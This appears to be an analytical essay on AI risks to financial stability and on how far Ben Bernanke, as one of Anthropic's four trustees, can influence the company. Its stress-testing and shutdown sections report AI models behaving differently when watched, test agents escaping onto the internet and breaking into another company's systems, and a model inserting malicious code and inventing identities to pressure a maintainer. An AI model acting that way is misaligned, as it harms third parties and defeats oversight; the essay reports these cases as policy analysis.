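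This is a good reason to expect a smaller crisis than in 2008. Still, in 2007 Bernanke cited reassuring estimates of subprime losses and missed the danger in short-term funding. To avoid repeating that mistake, regulators need to know who has lent to AI companies and which of those lenders could face a run. The BIS says the terms of many deals are poorly disclosed and that some borrowers may have pledged the same asset more than once.

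In *The AI Threat to Financial Stability* (2026), Brian Judge, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, noted that Kevin Warsh did not mention financial stability when he announced a Fed task force on AI. Judge described the future as a coin flip between a financial crisis if AI spending fails and mass unemployment if it pays off. This leaves out the possibility that AI companies earn enough to repay their debts while most employers adopt AI slowly. But he is right that the Fed would be unwise to study AI's effects on jobs and inflation while ignoring the debt.

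### Why shared dependence matters

AI could still fail across society even if banks were secure and AI companies had no debt. Suppose ten firms each use a different AI model, and each model has a 1% chance of a disabling fault this year. If the faults are independent, the chance that all ten firms fail together is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is practically zero. If all ten use the same model, the chance is 1%.

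| | Ten models, one firm each | Two models, five firms each | One model, ten firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of failures | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one firm fails | 9.6% | 2% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail together | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.01% | 1% |

The average number of failures is the same in each column, and a year without any failures is most likely when everyone shares one model. An inspector who visited the firms one at a time would find the same 1% risk everywhere. But if one of ten hospitals loses its scheduling system, ambulances can take patients to the other nine, which is impossible if all ten lose it on the same morning.

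Sharing a model can still make sense if it is much more reliable. If its chance of a fault were 0.1%, the average number of failures would drop from 0.1 to 0.01. Whether that justifies the risk of a joint failure depends on how much worse it is for ten hospitals to fail at once than in different years. Adding a second model reduces the chance of a complete failure from 1% to 0.01%, but only if the two don't share a weakness, such as reliance on the same cloud provider.

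Dependence on AI is a central concern of *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), which Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier wrote for the August meeting of central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He argues that the failure of one bank may stay contained, but a flaw in a widely used model simultaneously affects everyone who depends on it.

He also thinks this dependence grows by itself. Drivers who rely on satellite navigation forget how to find their way, and shops stop selling paper maps. Similarly, a bank that hands its fraud checks to AI may lose the staff who knew how to do them. Brunnermeier's slides give the withdrawal of Mythos in June as an example of dependence on AI. A government order caused that withdrawal, so the 1% in the table should cover political decisions as well as technical faults.

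A related worry is that firms using the same model will all make the same decision, such as selling the same shares. The evidence is mixed. Brunnermeier cites research in which simple trading algorithms coordinated more than large language models, which behaved unpredictably and differently from one another. Shared outages are a more certain problem, because when a model is switched off, every firm that uses it loses access.

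### Stress tests

In 2009, the Fed and other regulators calculated whether 19 banks could survive a deep recession. Brunnermeier proposes a new scenario for such tests, in which a widely used AI model fails, hackers compromise it, or it suddenly disappears from the market. Testers would check whether banks could switch to a rival or older model and keep essential services running.

The test would have to cover all the banks together. Suppose 60 banks use one developer's model, and each plans to switch to the same rival in an emergency. Each plan looks fine separately, but if the rival has spare computing capacity for only 15 banks, the other 45 would be left without a model. Regulators could run a similar test for hospitals or electricity companies, though they would first have to find out which models those organisations use.

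Brunnermeier suggests a second scenario in which AI companies suddenly lose value. In early 2026, the software industry lost about a fifth of its market value within weeks because of fears that AI agents would replace business software. Testing for a sudden fall in AI companies' value would be a fairly ordinary financial stress test, and regulators already have most of the methods for it.

For AI developers, the closest counterpart is testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, which Anthropic, its main rivals and the UK government's AI Security Institute all do. But the 2009 bank stress tests estimated losses in dollars, which regulators could compare with each bank's capital. There is no agreed unit for adding up a model's ability to help a hacker, its tendency to deceive users and the harm of an outage. A developer can report that a model passed its tests, but it can't report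 how much loss society could absorb if the tests were wrong.

Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. Brunnermeier cites experiments in which some models changed their behaviour when they inferred that someone was watching, although the experimenters had set up the situations to provoke this. Banks also try to look good in stress tests, but the test doesn't affect how their loans perform.

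Testing an AI agent can cause the kind of harm the test is meant to detect. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that models in a test of hacking skills had escaped onto the internet and broken into part of the AI company Hugging Face's systems. In August, the AI Security Institute reported that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions in ten of 122 test runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person in charge, who refused. In both sets of tests, the testers had switched off or reduced some normal safeguards, so the results are weak evidence of how often such things happen in everyday use. They do show that AI testers, unlike bank examiners reviewing accounts, need secure facilities.

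### Safety buffers

Capital is a bank's safety buffer. In an article on interest.co.nz, Lenny Mendonca and Martin Baily propose that spare capacity could be the equivalent for AI. Providers that have become critical to the financial system would have to prove they had backup systems, instead of meeting the capital requirements that apply to the largest banks.

Backup systems protect against outages because a second data centre can take over when the first fails. They do not help if the model itself is flawed, since both data centres would be running the same model. Customers would then need access to a different model, or staff who can do the work without one.

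A developer can also keep a safety margin by strengthening its safeguards before a model is clearly dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. This is a little like a bank holding more capital than its expected losses require, except that Anthropic could not say how large its margin was, as a bank can.

Financial reserves could help with smaller harms. If a day-long outage cost customers $200 million, a developer with a $10 billion reserve could compensate them for 50 such outages. But money can't bring back people who die in a disaster that AI helped to cause. It also can't reverse the theft of a dangerous model, because the thieves can copy it as often as they like. The ESRB thinks malicious groups will probably obtain models as capable as today's restricted ones eventually, through leaks, theft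 or their own research.

Regulators have faced a mild version of this measurement problem with banks. They require banks to hold some capital against cyberattacks and other operational failures, though Bloomberg reports that banks have sometimes objected because such risks are harder to measure than bad loans. An imperfect measure therefore doesn't have to rule out a buffer, but it does make the buffer's size somewhat arbitrary.

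### Plans for orderly failure

Since the 2008 crisis, large American banks have had to write "living wills", plans for closing down without a public rescue or serious harm to others. An AI developer's plan would cover who runs its models if it goes bankrupt, how long customers keep their service, and who guards the models against theft. The plan should also set aside enough money for security, because a company running out of cash may be tempted to cut security spending.

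Brunnermeier wants rules that make it easy to switch between developers and that keep older models available. This would protect customers even if a developer collapsed without a good plan. But companies benefit when customers find it hard to leave, and older models may lack the latest safeguards.

Planning for the models themselves is harder. Brunnermeier calls the "kill switch", which would let operators turn off a dangerous system, partly an illusion. If regulators suddenly stopped all AI trading, some firms would be left with half-completed transactions that were meant to protect them from losses. Prices could also fall sharply because the algorithms that normally buy and sell would be gone.

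He proposes keeping a separate market in which people trade more slowly, so that essential business can move there when the AI market closes. People would have to use this market regularly, or they would lose the skills to run it. This would make trading less efficient on ordinary days. Hospitals could keep a similar fallback by running their schedules by hand for one day each month.

Even a good fallback works only if shutting a system down ends the danger. Administrators can take control of a failed bank and decide what happens to its loans. But if a developer has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall all the copies. An AI agent that has gained access to other computers might also keep running after its operator switches off the original.

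### System-wide supervision

Macroprudential oversight is supervision aimed at the stability of the whole system instead of the soundness of each firm. It became much more important after 2008, when regulators realised that steps to protect one bank could hurt the rest. A bank that sells its bonds to raise cash becomes safer, but if every bank does so on the same day, bond prices collapse and they all become weaker.

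A supervisor of this kind would start by mapping who depends on which AI models. Mendonca and Baily want regulators to identify the AI developers, cloud companies and chip makers that the financial system can't do without. They cite an October 2025 report from the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, which found that such monitoring was still at an early stage because of data gaps and a lack of standard categories.

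A complete map of which services depend on AI would be difficult to make. The ESRB points out that even a single bank may struggle to track everywhere it uses AI. A hospital could depend on Claude without knowing it if its scheduling software uses Claude. AI developers could help by reporting how much of their business comes from essential services, but they don't always know what their customers' customers do.

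It is also unclear who should use the map. A central bank can tell banks to reduce a dangerous concentration of loans, but no single supervisor has authority over hospitals, power companies and AI developers. The largest developers serve many countries, so a government could miss a risk that starts in another country. Brunnermeier therefore calls for central banks and supervisors to coordinate internationally, at least on finance.

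He also suggests that no developer should release a model unless the supervisor already has a more capable one. This would help supervisors understand what they are regulating. But developers build the most capable models, so the supervisor would probably have to get its model from a company it oversees. The rule would also give developers a reason to delay sharing their best work, or governments a reason to join the race to build stronger models.

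### Emergency lending

Because the Fed can create dollars, it could keep lending in 2008 when private lenders stopped, but no institution can produce a tested replacement for a failed AI model overnight. Dollars are also interchangeable, while a replacement model may make different mistakes from the original, so a hospital would have to test it before trusting it with patients.

The nearest counterpart is a backup prepared in advance. Brunnermeier notes that governments often have to provide one, as several central banks do by keeping cash ready in case electronic payments fail. When a blackout hit Spain and Portugal in April 2025, people could pay only in cash. A government could similarly keep computing capacity in reserve, or maintain a simple AI model for vital services.

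Bagehot's distinction between solvent and insolvent borrowers is also useful for AI. A public backup could help customers who have temporarily lost access to a good model. If a model turned out to have a dangerous flaw, the priority would be to stop people from using it.

Moral hazard would also return, because a hospital that expects the government to supply a backup has less reason to pay for its own. The government could reduce the problem by charging for emergency access, much as Bagehot wanted central banks to charge high interest. But it would still struggle to refuse a hospital that had made no preparations, just as governments have struggled to let big banks fail.

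Ordinary emergency loans would give AI companies only limited help in a crash. They could keep a sound company going through a few bad months, but they couldn't save one whose customers will never pay enough to cover its debts. Judge also objects on political grounds, arguing that rescuing both AI companies and Wall Street would probably destroy what remains of the Fed's independence.

### Is financial regulation a good model?

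One argument for copying financial regulation is that its designers have dealt with private companies whose failures hurt outsiders. Few other regulators have as much experience with businesses that look safe individually but can fail together. The ECB credits reforms since 2008 with helping banks through later shocks. A new AI supervisor could start with finance's existing methods for inspecting firms, running crisis exercises and sharing information across borders.

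The obvious objection to borrowing from financial regulation is that it failed badly in 2008. The Fed had the power to set mortgage standards and didn't use it in time. The reforms that followed did not prevent later failures, such as Silicon Valley Bank's in 2023. Strict rules for banks have also moved some risky lending to funds that regulators know less about. Tougher rules for the leading AI developers could similarly push some customers towards less careful ones.

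Brunnermeier thinks detailed rules invite companies to game them, and that cleverer AI would make this worse, so he prefers simple, strict rules. But he also suggests, as an alternative, that supervisors could vet the AI models that financial firms use, much as they have approved banks' own risk models since 2004.

That precedent should make an AI regulator cautious. Suppose a bank must hold $8 of capital for a $100 loan under the standard rules. If its own model rates the loan as 40% as risky, the bank needs $3.20, so it gains by underestimating risk. Regulators later agreed on a minimum of 72.5% of the standard requirement across a bank's business, which would be $5.80 here. AI developers have the same conflict of interest when they test their own models, but a regulator can't easily set a minimum without an agreed measure of harm.

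Financial rules also work partly because bankers fear losing their money, their jobs or their freedom. An AI system has no such fears, as Brunnermeier points out, so rules for AI trading have to target the developers and users responsible for it. This leaves a gap when a system does something that none of them intended or could have predicted.

On balance, the financial tools suit outages and excessive debt much better than they suit AI that acts against its operators' wishes. Governments could start mapping dependence on AI and testing backups now, using existing methods. Brunnermeier and Landau (2026) argue in *The next financial crisis could spiral into mutual destruction* that the damage from a crisis depends more on the response than on the first shock. That fits what happened in 2008, but it assumes that a good response is still possible after the shock.

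Drug approval may be a better model for irreversible harm, because regulators demand evidence before a company can sell the product. But clinical trials work well partly because drugs don't act strategically or deceive the people testing them, and an AI agent might do both.

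## Can one trustee put this expertise to use?

Bernanke could understand all of these dangers and still change nothing at Anthropic, because he is one of four trustees and has no seat on the board or authority over management. Other people have to act on his opinion before it becomes a company decision.

### From an opinion to a decision

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model next month, but Bernanke thinks it should wait three months so that banks can fix software the model could break into. The table shows how he might try to get that delay.

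| Step | What it takes | Whom it binds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bernanke advises the company's leaders | A conversation or a memo | Nobody |
| The trustees agree with him | Probably three of the four | Nobody outside the Trust |
| The Trust elects or removes directors | Probably the same three | The company, which must accept the change |
| The board votes to delay the model | Four of seven directors, if every seat is filled | Anthropic's managers |

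*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, under the final prospectus, existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote. They presumably decide on directors the same way, so Bernanke would probably need to persuade two of his three colleagues, who specialise in global health, national security and physics.

Even a unanimous Trust can't order the board to delay the model. The law requires directors, including those the Trust chose, to use their own judgement about what is right for the company. They would listen to the trustees, who can remove them, but they could still decide that the banks have had enough time.

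The Trust also has a thin majority on the board, since it elects four directors and shareholders elect three in a general vote. If those three wanted to release the model on time, all four of the Trust's directors would have to vote for the delay. Zinner notes that one of the Trust's four seats carries an additional approval requirement. If a disagreement over that seat left it empty, the board could split three against three. Under the charter in force in early October, the chief executive broke ties.

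Replacing directors takes time as well. The seat that Jay Kreps left in May was still empty on 7 October. A Trust that needs more than four months to find one director can't realistically replace several in the month before a release, unless it already has candidates waiting.

The right to advance notice helps with only some decisions. The examples that loops found in the charter are transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares, neither of which describes an ordinary product release.

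Bernanke's best route is probably the more modest one of raising questions with the board's safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, KSL reported. The Trust elected both of them. In the spring, for example, Bernanke could ask them what would happen to banks if the next model could attack widely used software, and they could put the question to managers long before anyone had set a release date. He would not need a vote to do this, but the two directors would have to take him seriously.

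### What the founders' special share controls

The trustees also have to take the founders into account. Anthropic's five classes of stock separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
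| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |

The founders can decide most general votes with the Class F share alone. If every Class A shareholder votes against them, they still win by 50.1% to 49.9%. In the filing, Anthropic warned people buying Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Amazon and Google, which together own about 28% of the company, have no general vote.

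This share lets the founders choose the other three directors, but not remove the Trust's directors. As Popular AI points out, the founders and the Trust can therefore elect the whole board between them. This helps a trustee because impatient investors can't vote out a board that delays a model. The drawback is that other shareholders also can't vote to stop the founders if the founders want to hurry.

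*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how the founders' control could end. If most of them can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so the trustees could become much more powerful after the founders leave. That may be many years away, and Bernanke is already 72.

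### How the founders and employees can overrule the Trust

The Trust's powers have never been entirely secure. When Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023, it described "failsafe" provisions that let large majorities of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The required majorities were to grow as the Trust gained power. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a commentary on an earlier charter, quotes some of the details, including a route in the early years that needed a majority of the founders' voting stock and a majority of the shares from the first large funding round, among other approvals.

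The public listing changed who has power over the Trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. The employees' Class E shares carry votes only on certain limited matters, but if that is right, the employees help decide whether the trustees keep their powers.

Employees could be a safeguard. Many people joined Anthropic because they care about safety, and they might refuse to help the founders weaken the Trust to get a product out sooner. But they also work for the executives the Trust is supposed to oversee, and those who own shares gain when the price rises. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that an employee who joins a rival loses the special voting stock. People who leave for another AI developer in protest therefore lose those votes.

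There is a decent argument for an override. The law professor Jesse Fried, criticising the independent board that the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's kept after Unilever bought it, told Fortune (2026) that its members "couldn't easily be removed", however much damage they did to the parent company. Seven American states divested almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in the dispute over that board's decisions. A few trustees with permanent power over a company worth more than a trillion dollars could do far more harm if they judged badly.

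An override is most tempting when the Trust is doing its job. If trustees blocked a profitable but dangerous project, the founders and employees would have both a reason to override them and the votes to do it. A long delay before an override took effect would reduce this risk, because people would have time to calm down and the public would have time to object.

Outsiders can now check the trust's terms. Rijo reports that on 26 October Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement among the 33 exhibits to its registration statement. This is a clear improvement, but it doesn't make the trustees' work public, because the agreement sets out what they may do and doesn't record what they have advised or how they voted.

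The public can't enforce the agreement, either. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the company could sue to enforce the Trust's terms, and so could groups of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough. If the trustees neglected their duty to humanity, the public would have to rely on the company or those stockholders to sue.

### Is the Trust powerless?

In the Trust's early years, critics argued that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The complaint was reasonable when the Trust elected only a minority of directors and nobody outside could read its rules, but it is weaker now that the trustees elect most of the board and the trust agreement is public.

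But Narasimhan's election was an easy test, since Daniela Amodei praised him warmly when the Trust appointed him. There is no public case of the trustees removing a director or electing one over the founders' objections, so nobody knows what would happen if they tried.

The nearest example, OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023, is discouraging. Legal authority didn't help the directors once nearly all of the company's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, as Fortune reports. Most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. Who "actually gets to say no" at Anthropic, as Stokel-Walker puts it, depends partly on how its staff would respond.

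Anthropic's trustees would start from a slightly better position than OpenAI's board did, because the company told investors and employees about the Trust's powers in advance. Delaying one model would also be a much smaller shock than dismissing a popular chief executive. In a similar confrontation, Bernanke and his colleagues would need to explain themselves quickly and in detail, which OpenAI's board failed to do.

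Money limits the directors too. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments, mostly for computing, fall due in the year after 30 September. The company would still have to pay those bills if the directors approved a delay. But it expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, enough to cover about 20 months of payments at that rate, so it could afford to wait three months for one model. The harder problem is that customers might move to a competitor in the meantime.

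Mowshowitz's distinction between a good-governance body and an AI safety body applies to the imaginary delay. Bernanke could ask good-governance questions, such as whether the company had consulted banks, who had approved the release and what would happen if the estimate of the risk was wrong. He couldn't judge for himself whether the tests had found everything the model could do to a bank's software, and neither could Shah or Fontaine. Stubbs, a physicist who advises the government on national security, could probably follow the technical argument but is not a specialist in AI safety.

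Still, a body that is good at governance can make a company safer. The Fed's delay in setting mortgage standards had little to do with advanced economics, and a persistent trustee might catch a similar gap at Anthropic. However, the Trust lacks the ability to catch an error in the technical work itself.

### What a reputation is worth

The listing has strengthened the argument that well-known trustees are hard to ignore. Shares have traded since November, when the company sold them at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth around $20 billion at that price. If Bernanke resigned in protest and the shares fell by 5%, each co-founder would lose about $1 billion on paper.

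The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so charities would bear most of that loss. But a public quarrel with a former Fed chair would also worry customers, regulators and staff. The threat might therefore influence a decision even if Bernanke never voiced it.

Bernanke can resign in protest only once, though, and afterwards he would have no access to the company's plans. He would also have to explain his reasons himself. American securities rules require a listed company to disclose when a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company is run, but a trustee is not a director. If Bernanke left quietly, investors might learn only that the Trust had another vacancy. By contrast, if the Trust removed a director, Anthropic would have to report the change within four business days.

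The listing may also make a trustee hesitate to issue a public warning, because doing so could wipe tens of billions of dollars off the company's value. Central bankers have the same problem, and Bernanke says it shaped his first explanation of Lehman's failure. Such caution can be sensible in a crisis, but it is less useful in a trustee whose public warnings are supposed to restrain a company.

### Cuéllar's move to Anthropic

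Trustees are not allowed to own a stake in Anthropic, but they still might not be independent of it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three trustees who chose Bernanke in July 2026, left the Trust in August for an executive job at the company. He had been a trustee for about seven months.

Nobody has shown that the prospect of a job influenced anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. The date when he and the company began to discuss the post isn't public. If they began before 9 July, he was discussing a job with the company while helping to choose a fellow trustee to oversee it.

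The larger problem is the example it sets for other trustees. A trustee who hopes to work for Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, and the job could come with shares that trustees cannot own. The rule against holding a financial stake would then protect trustees' independence only until they leave.

Two earlier departures looked better because neither trustee left to join the company they had overseen. Jason Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with the policy work of the RAND Corporation, which he ran. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to lead AI safety work at a US government institute.

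Anthropic's argument is that Cuéllar had rare expertise and already understood the company. Governments and companies often hire from the same small group of experts. A waiting period would still allow such hiring while reducing the temptation. Fed governors who leave before their terms end must wait two years before working for a bank in the Federal Reserve System. A similar rule for trustees would be easy to write, and it would restrict Anthropic very little unless the company planned to hire more trustees.

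This particular temptation is probably weak for Bernanke, who is in his seventies and has already had his career.

### Bernanke's posts at Citadel and Pimco

Bernanke's outside work raises a different question. In April 2015, a little over a year after he left the Fed, he became a paid adviser to Citadel, a large hedge fund, and then to Pimco, one of the world's biggest bond investors. He said at the time that he had turned down banks to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. It isn't clear whether he still holds either post.

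If he does, both could cause trouble. Citadel trades shares, and a trustee may learn before the market does that a model is late or that a director is about to leave. The law forbids him to pass on such information for trading. But people might suspect that he had, which would be awkward for a trustee whose value depends so much on his reputation.

Pimco has a financial interest in the AI boom. In 2025 it was the main lender to a huge data centre for Meta in Louisiana. If Bernanke advised Anthropic to slow down, and other developers did the same, demand for computing might fall and some of its data-centre loans would look riskier. He might never think about Pimco while giving the advice, but the other trustees would need to know about the connection to judge for themselves whether it had affected him.

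The rule against owning part of Anthropic covers only one kind of conflict. A stake in a competitor, lender or supplier could affect a trustee's judgement just as much. The simplest remedy would be a public register of each trustee's paid work and a rule that trustees stay out of decisions that affect their other employers. If Bernanke gave up the posts years ago, Anthropic would only need to say so on its website.

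### How secure is a trustee compared with a Fed chair?

As Fed chairman, Bernanke had a four-year term and a seat on the Board of Governors that could last 14 years. The law allows a president to remove a governor only for cause, which has traditionally meant misconduct, not a disagreement over interest rates. This protection is imperfect. In August 2025 President Trump announced that he was firing Governor Lisa Cook, but the courts let her keep her seat while they considered her challenge.

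Trustees serve one-year terms, which the Trust can renew any number of times. The main threat to an outspoken trustee is therefore that the other trustees could decline to renew the term. That is safer than depending on the chief executive, but a trustee who disagrees with all the others still takes a risk. If Bernanke annoyed his colleagues by warning of a danger, they could let his term lapse after a year, even if he was right.

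The company has some influence over new trustees too. Under the final prospectus, the trustees must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before they appoint anyone. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to run such a committee, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because the Trust elects most of the board, and the company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, KSL reports.

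The difference in resources may matter more than job security. At the Fed, Bernanke had hundreds of economists working for him, and examiners who could demand a bank's records. A trustee has nothing comparable. If he thinks Anthropic's economists have left recessions out of a model, he can say so, but he can't assign a team to build a better one.

Even so, Bernanke had less power as Fed chair than it seemed. He had one vote on an interest-rate committee with up to 12 voting members, and he got his way mostly by talking to colleagues before meetings and compromising on details. Those habits would suit the Trust well, although he is not its chair and doesn't set its agenda.

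### Larry Summers at OpenAI

Another prominent economist has already helped oversee an AI developer. Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary and president of Harvard, joined OpenAI's board in November 2023 as part of the deal that brought Sam Altman back as chief executive. He left in November 2025, after Congress released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

Little is known about what Summers did on OpenAI's board. He and the board's chair, Bret Taylor, oversaw an outside review of Altman's dismissal. The review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust and that Altman's conduct had not required it. OpenAI hired its first chief economist in 2024, but there is no public evidence that this was Summers' idea. He was also on the board in May 2025, when OpenAI gave up a plan to end its non-profit parent's control. The company attributed the decision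 to talks with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had legal power over the plan.

Summers's time at OpenAI is at most a weak sign that Bernanke will have little influence. Summers had no visible effect on OpenAI's economic policy, even though he had a vote on the board, which a trustee doesn't. But the board's discussions were private, so he may have changed decisions that nobody outside heard about. OpenAI also needed him for something other than economic advice. It had just lost most of its board and wanted a respected name to calm investors and officials. His departure had nothing to do with AI or economics, so it isn't evidence of whether the arrangement worked.

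The comparison does show one practical risk of appointing a famous overseer, since a scandal in his private life can remove him from the board as quickly as a dispute over safety can.

### Bernanke's first five months

By early December 2026, there was almost no public record of what Bernanke had done at Anthropic. The only decision he certainly had a vote in was the appointment of Christopher Stubbs in October. Cuéllar had left by then, so the choice fell to Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke, and any two of them could have decided it. Stubbs is a physicist, so his appointment brought the Trust a little closer to the technical side of AI.

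Bernanke might have influenced some of what Anthropic has done since he joined in July, such as publishing its economic scenarios in September and announcing the Public Benefit Fund in October. But the scenarios came out only two months after he joined, and economists usually need longer to build such a model. Anthropic has not credited him with either, and it did not add economics to the list of trustees' fields in its prospectus.

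This silence is weak evidence either way. When Bernanke reviewed the Bank of England's forecasts, he published his findings, and the Bank had to answer them. The Trust publishes no such reports, so outsiders couldn't distinguish a trustee who had persuaded the directors to plan for a financial crash from one who had attended a few meetings and said nothing.

Some later signs would be easier to interpret. The trustees might elect a director who has supervised banks or managed a financial crisis. Anthropic's economists might add a recession to their scenarios, or the Public Benefit Fund might sell some of its shares early and hold safer assets. None of these would prove that Bernanke was responsible, but they are the kinds of changes to expect if people at Anthropic were listening to him.
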